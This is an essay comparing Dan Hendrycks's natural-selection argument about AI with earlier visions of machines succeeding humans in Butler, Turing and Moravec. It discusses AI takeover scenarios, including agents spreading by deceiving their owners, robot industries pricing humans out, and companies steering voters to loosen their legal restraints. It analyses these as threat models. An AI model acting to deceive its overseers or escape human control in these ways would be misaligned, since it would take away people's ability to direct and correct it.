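# Dan Hendrycks's natural-selection argument about AI and its predecessors from Samuel Butler to Hans Moravec

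## What natural selection requires, and the arguments being compared

The succession vision is the claim, made by several writers since the 1860s, that machines will replace humans as the leading form of life or intelligence, and that this will continue evolution rather than break with it. The English writer Samuel Butler published an early version in 1863, four years after Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and the roboticist Hans Moravec developed it in two books near the end of the twentieth century. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks made a related forecast in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), but as a warning. He argued that competition among companies and armies will favour AI agents that act selfishly towards humans, and that humans may lose control of their future as a result.

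All three writers use the word "evolution", which people apply to anything from the history of life to the development of new phones. How much their arguments have in common depends on what each writer's use of the word implies. Biologists can say fairly exactly what natural selection, the part of evolution that Darwin discovered, requires.

### Three conditions, none of which mentions genes

Natural selection is change in a population because some variants leave more copies or descendants than others and the difference carries over to the next generation. In 1970 the American geneticist Richard Lewontin set out what a population needs for this to happen. Hendrycks gives the Lewontin conditions as follows:

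1. Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
2. Retention: later versions tend to resemble earlier ones.
3. Differential fitness: different variants spread at different rates.

Natural selection stops if any one of its requirements is missing. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) points out that people feared runaway copying long before Darwin, and cites the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, which goes back at least to the Greek satirist Lucian in the second century. The apprentice enchants a broom to carry water, forgets the spell that stops it and splits it with an axe, but each half keeps carrying water. The brooms multiply without selection because they are all the same. If they differed a little in how hard they were to chop, the apprentice's chopping would select among them, and the house would fill with the brooms he was worst at destroying.

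Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of natural selection outside biology. Early browsers such as Mosaic and Netscape Navigator could show little more than static pages. Later ones added video, tabs, pop-up blockers and extensions, which created variation. Developers built each release on the previous one and borrowed features from rivals, which provided retention. Users downloaded some browsers far more than others, so the browsers differed in fitness. Microsoft's Internet Explorer had an advantage unrelated to quality because certain websites required it and users could not remove it from their computers. It declined anyway as pages broke and its reputation worsened, and Microsoft issued the final version in 2022. Microsoft's newer browser, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. The technology that succeeded in one company's product now spreads through a competitor's,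 even though no genes passed between them and Chrome is not Edge's parent in any ordinary sense.

Resemblance between one version and the next is therefore enough, however it comes about. Hendrycks supports this point with the Price equation, which splits the change in a trait's average into a part due to selection and a part due to changes in transmission. The equation has no term for genes. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept this point but reject his conclusion about AI. The summary of their critique, *The Selfish Machine*, describes natural selection as "substrate neutral", meaning that it can run in any medium where the minimal conditions hold.

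The conditions are also very easy to meet. Hendrycks lists ten kinds of thing that satisfy them, including scientific theories, legal systems, musical genres and car designs. Showing that AI agents meet them is therefore little evidence on its own that AI will displace humans, since car designs meet them too and nobody expects those to displace us. Hendrycks accepts this, noting that many evolving things are not agents, cannot exist without humans, or barely compete with us. He takes the conditions to establish that some selection will act on AI, but not how intense it will be.

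In an appendix, Hendrycks adds a stricter version of the requirements for natural selection, from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith. The trait has to help cause the spread, so a popular browser's blue icon does not count if it played no part in making the browser popular. Copying also must not push the trait steadily in one direction. If faster browsers always win more users, but every new release is slower than the last because engineers keep adding features, browsers could get slower on average despite selection for speed. This condition matters for AI because developers deliberately rework each generation.

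### Fitness

Fitness, in this sense, is how far a variant propagates. For an AI system, it means how much people or other systems copy, imitate or deploy it. A mediocre program that ships on every phone is therefore fitter than a brilliant one that nobody adopts. Hendrycks compares AI systems with commercial products. When a product sells well, its maker keeps improving it and competitors imitate it, as they did with TikTok's short clips. He also observes that a system can gain users, and therefore fitness, by being useful or merely by appearing useful.

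Small differences in how often things are copied compound over time. Suppose two versions of an assistant each begin with half the market, and in every round of copying one leaves 11 copies for every 10 the other leaves. The version that leaves more copies has about 92% of the market after 25 rounds and about 99% after 50. Because the change depends on the number of rounds rather than the number of years, Hendrycks expects AI populations to change much faster than animal ones. A human generation takes decades, whereas software can copy and modify other software in minutes or less.

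### Darwin's pigeon breeders

Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* with farm animals and domestic pigeons. He argued that pigeon breeds as different as fantails, which have extra tail feathers, and pouters, which have huge inflated crops, all descended from the common rock pigeon. Breeders had produced them by choosing which birds would mate in each generation. This is artificial selection, in which a breeder or designer chooses which variants get copied. In the wild, selection happens without anyone choosing. A hawk catches the slower pigeon, the faster one breeds, and pigeons get faster, although neither bird intended this.

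The three conditions hold in both cases, but the selector differs. The selector is whoever or whatever determines which variants leave copies. A fancier can select for a tail that would be a serious handicap in the wild, and can select for something else the next spring.

Darwin saw that the line between natural and artificial selection is not sharp. He described "unconscious" selection, in which people alter a breed without planning to, just by keeping and breeding from their best animals. A company that deploys whichever AI system earns the most is somewhat like these breeders. It chooses a system, but it may have no view on what AI systems should become over twenty product cycles. Hendrycks goes further and sets the distinction aside. He argues that if competition forces a firm's choices, those choices do little more than pass on the competitive pressure. On that view, nearly all industrial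 AI development already proceeds by natural selection. Boudry and Friederich think this discards too much of the distinction, and this has become the central disagreement in the debate over his paper.

### Why "evolved" does not mean "improved"

Selection produces variants that are better at spreading in their current environment. Whether they are also better in other ways depends on which traits helped them spread. Web browsers, for example, mostly improved for users, and the obvious reason is that users did much of the selecting.

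Natural selection also produces less agreeable results. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mothers then become ready to mate sooner, and Hendrycks cites an estimate that infanticide accounts for a quarter of cub deaths. A lion with a gene for kindness to all cubs would leave fewer cubs of his own, so the gene would not last. Humans inherited a strong appetite for sugar and fat that served their ancestors well but now makes people prone to obesity. Predators and prey devote substantial resources to evolving claws, shells and toxins against each other, and often neither side ends up better off than its ancestors. One figure in the paper shows several things evolving along an arrow, and Hendrycks explains in the caption that the arrow indicates time and not necessarily superiority.

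In the succession vision, machines are "the next stage of evolution." As a statement about selection, this means only that machines will propagate more successfully than humans. The phrase sounds like a recommendation, but any claim that this outcome would be good needs a separate argument.

### Butler, Moravec and Hendrycks

Butler (1835–1902) moved to New Zealand as a young man to farm sheep, and read Darwin there. He published his letter on machines in a Christchurch newspaper in 1863 and returned to the subject in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). He argued that machines, with humans as their breeders, are developing far faster than animals or plants ever did, and that they will come to dominate the earth as humans do now. Readers still disagree about how much of this he meant.

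Moravec, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that machines will eventually manage their own maintenance, reproduction and self-improvement, after which human culture can evolve without human bodies. He called this a "genetic takeover". In *Robot* (1998) he predicted that machines would reach human intelligence by 2040 and surpass it by 2050, and he was cheerful about it, describing them as "children of our minds". His use of evolution is looser than Hendrycks's, at least in some places. In *The Universal Robot* (1991) he drew what he called a "loose parallel" with the evolution of animal intelligence: industrial machinery without computers behaves about as flexibly as a single-celled organism, the best robots of the day resembled simple invertebrates, and reptile-like machines might follow within a decade. This parallel ranks machines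 by ability but does not include a mechanism that would make them more capable.

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in California, and most of his other papers are technical work for AI researchers. He argues that competition will select AI agents that spread their own information at humans' expense, whatever their makers intended, until humans become a displaced, second-class species. He calls such agents "selfish", and in the slides for his course on machine-learning safety he defines the word by behaviour rather than intent. A liver fluke that steers an ant up a blade of grass, to be eaten by a sheep or a cow, is selfish in this sense even though it has no intentions. Hendrycks restated the argument for general readers in Time's *Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, where he applied the same competitive dynamics to nations as well as companies.

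### Descent or resemblance

There is little sign that Hendrycks got anything from his predecessors Butler and Moravec. Neither man appears in the text or the 87 references of the fourth version of his paper, or in his lecture slides on the same argument. According to Analytics India Magazine's *The Darwinian Tale of AI Ruling The World*, Hendrycks told an interviewer that two other books had set him thinking: *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, in which the philosopher Daniel Dennett treats natural selection as an algorithm that can run on many materials, and *Moral Origins*, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's account of how humans came to have consciences. Both influences are clear in the paper, where Dennett appears in the extension of Darwinism beyond biology and Boehm in the discussion of how groups restrain bullies.

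Hendrycks has only a weak, indirect link to Butler. He cites a 1966 essay on "ultraintelligent" machines by the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing during the war, and Turing mentioned *Erewhon* in a 1951 lecture when he predicted that machines would take control. But Hendrycks cites Good on machines that improve themselves, not on evolution. He is more strongly connected to the succession vision through people he argues against. He quotes the AI scientists Jürgen Schmidhuber and Richard Sutton, and Google's co-founder Larry Page at second hand, as contemporaries who welcome or accept a future in which AI surpasses humanity. So he knew the vision in its current form, whether or not he had read its older authors.

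None of this rules out an acknowledgement elsewhere in his writing, or influence from work he read but never cited. Still, the case for inheritance has to rest on similarities between the arguments, and these can arise independently. Eyes evolved separately in several branches of life in response to the same problem of detecting light, and anyone who applies Darwin to machines may likewise end up near Butler's position without having read him. On the present evidence, it is safer to say that the arguments resemble each other than that one derives from another. The resemblance is worth testing in detail because an objection that defeats one argument may not apply to a similar one.

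Five questions bring out where the three agree and where they part:

- What evolves? It could be physical machines, as in Butler's letter, or a culture that moves from human brains into robots, or the information that makes up an AI agent, which may persist while the hardware under it changes every few years.

- Who or what selects? Butler's machines have human breeders. Hendrycks's agents have customers, firms and armies, all under pressure from rivals, and later perhaps other AI systems. Much turns on this, because a breeder who is free to choose differently can stop.

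- Which traits win? Usefulness to humans, general intelligence and a talent for deceiving one's owner would lead to very different successors.

- Is the outcome welcome? Moravec embraces it and Hendrycks finds such enthusiasm "deeply alarming", though they agree that machines could displace us.

- What could stop it? Butler's letter ends by calling for war to the death against machines. Hendrycks asks for safety research, for several decades without legal rights for AI systems, and for cooperation among states and companies to remove the competitive pressure itself.

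## 1863 to 1872: Samuel Butler on machines as the next dominant species

Butler sailed for New Zealand in the autumn of 1859, shortly before *On the Origin of Species* came out, and was among the early readers who understood it well. In December 1862 the Press, a Christchurch newspaper, published his dialogue in which one speaker uses local animals to explain natural selection to a reluctant friend. The settlers' cats had multiplied by eating the quail. Once the prey ran short, famine would kill the weaker and slower cats, much as a farmer culls his flock. Darwin came across a copy, not knowing who wrote it, and offered it to an English editor because it gave such a "clear and accurate" view of his theory. Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), a posthumous collection, reprints the dialogue and Darwin's letter.

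Six months after the dialogue, Butler applied the theory to machines in an 1863 letter signed "Cellarius". He returned to the idea repeatedly over the next nine years. In July 1865 he enlarged the letter for a London paper and published an essay against it in the *Press*. He then worked both positions into three chapters of *Erewhon*.

### From the lever to the *Great Eastern*

Butler begins *Darwin Among the Machines* by treating machines as a new kingdom of life alongside plants and animals, with the lever as its common ancestor and the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day, as its most advanced member. He traces the watch back to the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and suggests that if everyone took to watches, clocks might die out as the great reptiles did. Butler also finds a vestigial organ, the little knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe. On early pipes it was a broad,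 flat foot that kept the hot bowl off the table, and it shrank as smokers stopped resting their pipes that way.

Butler also argues that machines improve much faster than animals. In *Erewhon* he supposes that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years, and compares that with how far machines have come in the last thousand. People keep adding to machines' powers, including the power to regulate themselves, which Butler expects to become for machines what intellect is for us. He was presumably thinking of devices such as the governor, which holds a steam engine at a steady speed.

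Meanwhile, Butler says, people keep the machines going by fuelling and repairing them, building new ones and melting down the old. Every day more people spend their lives on this work, and it becomes harder to imagine doing without the machines. He predicts that humans will eventually be to machines what the horse and the dog are to humans. He adds that we may be quite comfortable, because machines will need our labour and so will treat us kindly, as we treat cattle. He assures his readers that eating meat has added far more to animals' happiness than it has taken away.

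Butler's claims about lineage and speed fairly describe nineteenth-century engineering. His step from human dependence on machines to human subordination is much weaker. He concedes that machines also depend on people, and would be at least as badly off without them as the British would be without their animals. Mutual dependence does not settle which side is in control, since a farmer depends on his sheep and still decides which ones to cull.

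Butler says that among machines, "subservience to the use of man" has played the part that natural selection plays among plants and animals. This is artificial selection, with people as the selectors. He explains that machines rarely have vestigial organs because people promptly discard useless parts. But a population bred for subservience should become more subservient over time, as dogs did, and in 1863 Butler had no explanation for how machines selected this way could come to dominate people.

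### The bumblebee and the clover

Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, whose title is roughly "nowhere" backwards, describes a country hidden behind mountains. Its people once had better machines than Victorian England but destroyed most of them, and the narrator gets into trouble for carrying a watch. He later translates "The Book of the Machines", the treatise by a professor of "hypothetics" that persuaded them to do so. The professor repeats Butler's 1863 argument and also responds to objections.

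One objection is that machines cannot reproduce. In 1863 Butler had mostly joked about this, writing that nothing would please people more than a fertile union between two steam engines. The professor grants that no one will see young engines playing outside the engine shed, but he argues that a reproductive system is just a system for reproduction, and that machines already make nearly all other machines. People have to set those machines to work, but he says red clover also needs help, since it cannot set seed unless a bumblebee carries its pollen. No one concludes that clover has no reproductive system. The bee is part of it, and people may be part of the machines' system in the same way.

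A harder version of the objection is that machines do not produce their own kind. Thimbles, for example, are made by a thimble-making machine, not by other thimbles. The professor answers that a butterfly does not directly produce a butterfly either. It lays an egg, which becomes a caterpillar, then a chrysalis, then a butterfly. He adds that a complicated machine is more like a city than a single animal, and that each of its parts comes from a different specialised breeder.

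As an answer to the claim that machines cannot evolve, this works. For retention, resemblance between versions is enough, and an engineer who copies last year's engine supplies it as well as an egg would. (Butler had no way of putting it like that, nearly a century before Lewontin, but he saw that reproduction through a third party is still reproduction.)

But engineers and their customers, unlike bees, seem able to stop developing a machine or ask for a different one. Bees have influenced what flowers look like by visiting some more than others, but they can't decide that clover has changed enough, and they would go hungry if they avoided it. Whether the comparison holds therefore depends on whether people are really free to refuse better machines, which Butler's professor discusses next.

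### "They serve that they may rule"

The professor presents the objection to his own argument well. His critics say that machines, however clever, will work for our advantage and not their own, and that any machine that stops being useful will go extinct. Because machines owe all their progress to serving human wants, the critics conclude, they must always remain our inferiors. Butler had left this problem open in 1863.

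The professor replies that a servant can become a master by steps too small to notice. If every machine, down to knives and clothing, and all knowledge of how to make them vanished at once, he says, humanity would be extinct in six weeks. He admits that people who use machinery wherever it pays seem to thrive, but he calls this the machines' art, because "they serve that they may rule." In his account, machines reward people for destroying a whole race of them if a better one replaces it, and people suffer when they neglect machines, use inferior ones, or fail to invent new ones.

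The professor's claim is about competition among the people who use machines. Animals improve because they struggle with each other and the stronger ones breed. Machines cannot struggle, so they "have got man to do their struggling for them". Anyone who fails to encourage the good machines and discard the bad falls behind his rivals, and the professor says he will be uncomfortable in various ways and may die. A mill owner who keeps his old looms on principle goes bankrupt without slowing the development of looms, because his competitors' looms spread.

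This is close to Hendrycks's 2023 argument that firms under enough competition only pass the pressure on and do not really choose. Butler made his version without any theory of markets, and it is much less developed. He treats the competitor as "man" in general, without distinguishing a trader who loses money from a country that loses a war, and he does not ask when competition is weak enough for people to refuse a machine and survive. The pressure he describes also favours machines that work well for their owners, so it explains why nobody can stop improving machines but not why the improved machines would come to have aims that conflict with ours.

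Butler anticipates less of Hendrycks's argument about deception. The steam engine in the professor's example does exactly what its owner expects, so it doesn't deceive him, even though the professor says that machines have "preyed upon" human greed and "betrayed" people into working for them. The owner correctly judges what he gains this year but is wrong about where a century of such gains will lead. Butler never considers a machine that spreads because it seems to work when it does not. In his scheme, such a machine would presumably fail and disappear.

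Butler does anticipate selfishness without intention. Early in the treatise, the professor describes a plant that closes its petals on flies but ignores raindrops and bits of stick. He finds it curious that something unconscious should attend so keenly to its own interest, and asks what consciousness would add. Hendrycks makes the same point with the example of a liver fluke. If an organism can pursue its interest without knowing it has one, a machine might too, and "they serve that they may rule" would then describe an effect that the machines need not have planned.

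### Destroying the machines, or only the new ones

The 1863 letter ends with a call for "war to the death" against machines. Butler wants every machine destroyed, without exception, and a return to humanity's primeval state. If someone objects that this is impossible, he says, that proves that the mischief is done and we are already slaves. The same reasoning would make us slaves to almost anything we depend on, including farming, which people cannot give up either but do not usually regard as slavery.

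The professor in *Erewhon* is more careful. Because destroying all machines would kill nearly everyone, he asks only for the abolition of everything invented in the last three hundred years and a halt to further progress. The Erewhonians settled on 271 years after a long dispute over whether to keep the mangle, a laundry press that the country's washerwomen relied on. The limit was just long enough to ban it. Civil wars followed that nearly ruined the country. The law now treats anyone who invents or improves a machine as having typhus, and illness is a crime in Erewhon.

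The idea behind the Erewhonian remedy is reasonable, despite its absurd details. The 1863 remedy targets the machines themselves, while the Erewhonian one mainly targets variation. People may keep old machines and go on making them, but without new designs, selection has almost nothing to act on. Erewhon can sustain this only while its mountains cut it off from foreign rivals. At the end of the novel, the narrator, back home, tries to raise money for a company that would ship the Erewhonians to Queensland's sugar plantations and convert them to Christianity. Butler leaves readers to wonder how a nation without modern machinery would resist.

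### Machines as extra limbs

Only one Erewhonian seriously tried to answer the professor, and he lost. He argued that machines are detachable parts of the human body, not a rival species. In his view, people differ from lower animals in that many of their limbs are separate from their bodies. A spade, for example, lengthens the forearm of the man digging with it.

Butler had first set this out in "Lucubratio Ebria", roughly "drunken night-thoughts", which *Canterbury Pieces* also reprints. He sent it from England, and the Press ran it on 29 July 1865. In it he calls it a mistake to follow "a previous correspondent", in fact Butler himself, who treated machines as creatures in their own right and expected them to triumph over us. He now argues that humans are "machinate" mammals, which evolve by adding tools. In his account, an ape that carried a stick for long enough came to stand upright.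 A pocket-book holds part of a man's memory, an umbrella is an organ for wet weather, and a railway train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. Butler still uses Darwin's vocabulary, saying that natural selection preserved the new limbs and that they descended with modifications, but he now applies it to the person and the tools together.

Someone who sees machines as human limbs can accept nearly every fact in the 1863 letter. Machines have lineages, they improve quickly and we cannot live without them, but all of this is equally true of hands. The two views disagree about what is evolving. A limb spreads only if its owner does well, so it does not compete with its owner, and on this view machines cannot replace humans as the dominant species.

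That reply works well for spades and umbrellas. It gets weaker as a machine does more without a person attached, and it fails where a machine can spread even though its users are worse off for having it. It also doesn't make the future look especially pleasant. Butler says the important varieties of humankind are now the rich and the poor, since a rich man can attach part of a steamship to himself and a poor man cannot. He calls the Rothschilds, the banking family, the most astonishing organisms yet seen. The limbs theorist in *Erewhon* worries instead that machinery may shelter weak bodies from competition until the body is a vestige and a person is nothing but a soul and some mechanism.

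### How serious Butler was

When *Erewhon* appeared in 1872, some reviewers thought Butler was making fun of Darwin, which upset him. In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, he called the idea that machines will supplant humanity "obviously absurd" and said he had first developed it "for mere fun". He put it in the novel to show how easily a little ingenuity can make an absurd idea plausible. His real target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which Bishop Joseph Butler had defended Christianity by comparing it with the course of nature. He had not said so in the book because it was irreverent enough already, and because a plausible argument would help it to sell. In the preface to the second edition, dated that June, he repeated the denial and described the chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", without naming the bishop. He had visited the Darwins by then, and in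 a letter of 30 May he assured Darwin that the new preface cleared him of any "villainy by the machines".

Butler had an obvious motive for saying all this to a man he admired and had apparently insulted, but the rest of the record mostly supports him. The enlarged version of his 1863 letter came out in London on 1 July 1865, four weeks before the Press printed his rebuttal of it. He was probably trying out arguments on both sides rather than announcing a belief.

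There is better evidence that Butler believed machines were extra human limbs than that he believed they would succeed humans. He presented "Lucubratio Ebria" as the product of late-night whisky, but he told a friend in the covering letter that he had weighed nearly every sentence and written it on tea. In his 1901 preface to *Erewhon*, he says the limbs view led him to the theory of evolution in his book *Life and Habit*, a theory he still believed to be "quite sound", but he makes no such claim for the succession view.

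That theory led Butler away from Darwinism. If a tool is a limb that someone made on purpose, he reasoned, then perhaps a limb is a tool that ancestors acquired by effort and passed on as habit. He published four books on evolution along these lines between 1878 and 1887. The last, *Luck, or Cunning?*, sought to discredit Darwin's "mindless theory" and replace it with a "mindful" one. Biologists kept the mindless theory. Butler's change of view matters to anyone who cites him as a Darwinian prophet of AI, because he came to reject the mechanism on which the prophecy depends. If evolution requires minds with wants, a steam engine can take part in it only as someone's tool.

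None of this shows that the 1872 argument is bad. Butler's disclaimer applies to the analogies, such as the mechanical kingdom, the feeding of engines and the clover, and much of the treatise depends on them. The passage on competition does not, because people who use worse machines lose ground to people who use better ones whether or not an engine is in any sense alive. Modern readers have the most reason to take this part of Butler seriously.

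Later readers have separated the joke from the argument differently. The American critic of technology Lewis Mumford discussed the 1863 letter in *The Pentagon of Power* (1970). According to Joost Rekveld's *darwin among the machines*, Mumford thought the final call to destroy the machines was the only part that shouldn't be taken entirely seriously. That is hard to reconcile with what Butler told Darwin, though it may be a fair response to the text. Rekveld himself objects to the idea of a "next successor in the supremacy of the earth", arguing that evolution has no top position to inherit and that ants, worms and plankton are doing better than we are by weight of living matter.

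Mumford's wider work suggests a more damaging criticism of Butler. Mumford held that the first great machines were made up of people, the regimented labourers who built the pyramids for Egyptian kings, and that modern technology still serves organised power of that kind. On this view, the men Butler described in 1863 as "bound down as slaves" to engines were working for mill owners and railway companies, who took the profits and could have run things differently. Saying that the machines ruled these men excuses the owners. Butler came close to seeing this in 1865, when he measured a rich man by the horsepower he could afford to set in motion.

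## 1929 to 1999: Bernal, Turing and Moravec's robot successors

Butler thought in 1865 that machines were detachable limbs, and the crystallographer J. D. Bernal, in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), expected people to attach them permanently. He thought people would colonise space and replace much of their bodies with machinery, and that each change would encourage the other, because someone who needs little oxygen or watery food is better suited to space. The historian Patrick McCray, in *Worldly Devils* (2015), describes the last stage of the scheme, in which these part-mechanical people preserve their memories and ideas in the machines joined to them. Bernal called the result "virtually a new species or several new species" and gave it, or something like it, about an even chance. He correctly said that it would depart from the usual methods of evolution, since people who rebuild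 themselves on purpose change through engineering rather than natural selection.

Alan Turing (1951) drew directly on Butler in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme in Manchester. He argued that machines could learn to think. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so at some stage we should expect them to take control as they do in *Erewhon*. He thought intellectuals would resist because they would fear for their jobs. His prediction depends on machines learning quickly and keeping what they learn, not on competition among machines or their owners. The nearest thing to selection in his work on learning happens inside a single machine. In one design, reward tends to fix the machine's current habits, while punishment disrupts them and opens them to random change.

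### The genetic takeover

Moravec supplied an evolutionary mechanism. He took the term "genetic takeover" from the Scottish chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who proposed in a 1982 book that the first things on Earth to evolve were clay crystals. In his account, the crystals copied their own defects as they grew, and some did better by making organic molecules that helped them. Eventually those molecules could copy themselves without the clay. In *Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway*, Moravec (1989) compared our genes to the clay and our culture to the organic molecules.

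In *After Life*, an article adapted from *Mind Children*, Moravec (1989) describes how more and more useful information came to be stored outside the genes, in brains, libraries and computers. Genes first built nervous systems that could learn, which let animals try new behaviours without growing new bodies. Animals then began passing on discoveries by example, and humans did so by language. Foresight let people discard some bad ideas before trying them, and information machinery sped up the process again. Humans still have to maintain the information stored outside the genes. Moravec concludes that our DNA will be "out of a job" once machines can maintain it and build their own replacements.

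Moravec thinks the mismatch between our biology and our culture is already uncomfortable. A figure in his book *Robot* shows an African village beside Manhattan and a stone axe beside a microchip, and he writes in the caption that culture changed much too fast for our biology to keep up.

In Moravec's account, culture is what evolves, whereas Butler's letter was about the machines themselves. This makes the succession sound like an inheritance, since the culture that wins is ours. Cairns-Smith's story makes that less comforting, because in it the clays made the molecules that replaced them, and no clay survives in a living cell. Culture also includes things as different as songs, tax codes and machine tools, and a robot economy could lose the songs even if it copied the machine tools forever.

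### Robots that design robots

Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, describes how machines would come to manage without us. He divides the process into four generations of general-purpose robot:

| Generation | Dates | Instructions per second | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1 billion | Reptile | Moves around and handles objects in ordinary buildings |
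| Second | 2010–2020 | 30 billion | Mammal | Learns from its own successes and failures |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1 trillion | Primate | Simulates its surroundings, practises in the simulation and imitates others |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 3 trillion | Human | Reasons, understands language and designs other robots |

A first-generation robot stuck in an awkwardly small kitchen needs new software or a different kitchen. A second-generation robot makes several false starts, then probably finds its own way of doing the job. Each generation takes over work that human-supervised factory computers did for the previous one, such as learning by trial and error or writing complicated programs. By the fourth generation, owners can give their robots instructions as broad as "earn a living" or "make more robots". At that point the machines no longer depend on engineers the way Butler's clover depends on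 bees.

People build these machines for profit. Moravec says in *After Life* that a household robot that is slow to adapt could lose "the battle for economic survival" to a rival manufacturer's product. *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec 1978) had already recommended putting robot factories on the moon or the asteroids to make more robots, as a fast-growing investment. In these passages, customers and investors do the selecting, and like Butler's mill owner, they need not want a successor to humanity.

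### His dates, and where things stand in 2026

Moravec's dates depend on an estimate of how much computing a brain does. In *After Life* he begins with the retina, the best understood large part of the human nervous system. About a million nerve fibres leave it, each reporting a result roughly ten times a second, and a computer vision program needed at least 100 instructions to produce one such result. That comes to a billion instructions a second. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times its volume, so he chose 10,000 as a compromise and arrived at ten trillion instructions a second. (His fourth generation of robots, with three trillion, falls somewhat short of this, which gives an idea of how rough the figures are.)

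Moravec estimated that the cost of computing had fallen by a factor of a thousand every twenty years since 1900, or by half every two years. If that continued, a supercomputer would match the brain a little after 2009 and a personal computer around 2030.

Moravec had previously predicted earlier dates. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) thought human equivalence might come in the 1980s. In 1978 he expected "truly smart machines by 2010", partly by analogy with animals. Evolution took about 300 million years to get from the first neuron to worms, another 300 million to reach early vertebrates, and 300 million more to reach us. Engineers had electronic switches by 1920 and electronic computers by 1950, and he expected semi-intelligent machines by 1980, so he thought another thirty years ought to be enough. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) expected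 human equivalence within forty years (by 2028). *Robot* moved the date to 2040, about fifty years later than he had predicted 22 years before.

The hardware forecasts have been the most accurate. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected cheap machines with enough power to match the brain in the 2020s. His *Rise of the Robots* (1999) gave 100 trillion instructions a second as the speed of robot brains that would begin to rival ours by 2050. A top graphics card for video games now performs around 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second, although an arithmetic operation is not quite the same as an instruction.

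*After Life* predicted that the first general-purpose robots would arrive around 2000, but in 2026 robots that can do the housework in an ordinary home without help are still unusual. Meanwhile, software has acquired several abilities that Moravec expected only from the fourth generation of robots, including conversation, programming and mathematical proof. He had better reason than most to expect this order, because he was known for pointing out that reasoning is much easier for machines than seeing and moving. He also predicted that the AI industry would have "superb intellectual capabilities" ready for robots to use by about 2030. But he expected these to come from programs that imitate conscious reasoning. In 1989 he thought neural networks, which are behind today's systems, worked best for simple learning of the kind slugs do.

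People still disagree about whether any AI system in 2026 counts as human-level, so 2028 and 2040 both remain possible dates for reaching that level. The takeover mechanism does not depend on either date.

### Robots bidding against each other

Moravec gives a mainly economic reason why cleverer machines might not go on working for us indefinitely, in a passage of *Robot* that later alarmed the computer scientist Bill Joy. He starts with an example from evolution. When a land bridge joined North and South America, placental mammals from the north, with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems, crossed it and wiped out nearly all the southern marsupials. (The exchange was less one-sided than this suggests, since the opossum spread north and now lives as far away as Canada.) He argues that robots would do the same to humans in a completely free market. Robot industries would compete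 with each other for matter, energy and space, driving prices beyond what people could pay.

Moravec gives a reason for conflict between humans and machines, which Butler's argument lacked. His robots don't need any hostile aim. They bid for land and electricity because other robots are bidding, and humans are priced out when robots can undercut them on everything they have to sell.

Moravec also argues in *Mind Children* that nobody can refuse the technology, because societies face competitive pressure just as organisms do. In his view, if the United States alone stopped developing technology, hostile countries would soon defeat it by force or its trading partners would overtake it, and the ideals behind its decision would lose most of their influence. Hendrycks also claimed, 35 years later, that rivalry between states and between firms forces AI forward, though he says far more about how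 the pressure works.

Moravec overstates the danger of giving up a technology. Italy closed its nuclear power stations after a 1987 referendum without being overrun by its neighbours. Giving up a technology is ruinous only when it gives rivals a very large advantage and they will not agree to give it up too. Moravec also considered a halt by the whole human race, but objected that a species that stands still will eventually meet a virus or an asteroid it cannot handle. This objection supports developing medicine and spaceflight, but he would need a further argument to show that these require machines that replace us.

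Moravec sometimes writes as though we have a choice. At the end of *Mind Children* he borrows the biologist Richard Dawkins's picture of natural selection as a blind watchmaker, and says that we, the watchmaker's handiwork, now have partial sight and can guide its hand. But it's hard to see how much guidance is possible if any country that drops out of the race falls behind the others.

### Pensions, company law and a police force of companies

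Actual markets are not completely free, and Moravec thought governments could use this to support people in comfort, perhaps for a long time. *The Age of Robots* has the most detailed version of the plan. Fully automated companies pay no wages, so in the extreme case their warehouses fill up with goods that nobody can afford. Moravec would tax the companies and pay out the money as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. He also mentions a proposal by James Albus, who ran the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, to give every citizen shares in automated industries. Only humans would ever have the vote.

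The machines would also have the law built into them. A robot company would plan with powerful modules, but much simpler ones, containing company law, human rights and anti-trust rules, would determine which outcomes it found desirable. Moravec thought a company built this way would have no desire to cheat, although it might interpret the law creatively until people had tuned the wording. "Police" clauses would make law-abiding companies act together against any outlaw, by refusing it services or by force. Anti-trust clauses would make overgrown companies split up. Hendrycks's AI Leviathan, a coalition of AIs and humans that restrains any AI trying to dominate, is a similar idea.

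Humans who wanted to become machines would have to give up their vote, their income, police protection and the right to live on Earth. They would receive enough money to set up a homestead in space.

Moravec describes several of the weak points himself:

- Communities that tax companies too heavily will drive them away, so competition limits what people can collect.

- Companies will compete for customers by building ever better models of human psychology, and will end up steering people "like adults redirecting toddlers". He treats this as a side effect of good service. But the customers are also the voters who set the taxes and write the laws, so a company that can steer them can weaken its own restraints.

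- The laws fade with distance. Companies do their riskiest research in space, and some of their divisions will outlive the parent firm. Out there, they rarely meet a situation that their built-in laws cover, and they keep redesigning themselves without any human voter to direct them.

These safeguards therefore protect a reserve on Earth, surrounded by something much more powerful. Moravec suggests extending the police clauses into a planetary defence, which would have to hold off competitors that he says will develop faster than Earth's economy. He does not claim that it could do so forever.

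### Parasites and constitutions

Selection is least restrained in Moravec's version of space. He calls the former humans and former companies there "Exes". Neighbours may eat any Ex that falls behind and reuse its matter, energy and useful thoughts. He expects this to happen routinely to people who wait too long to leave Earth.

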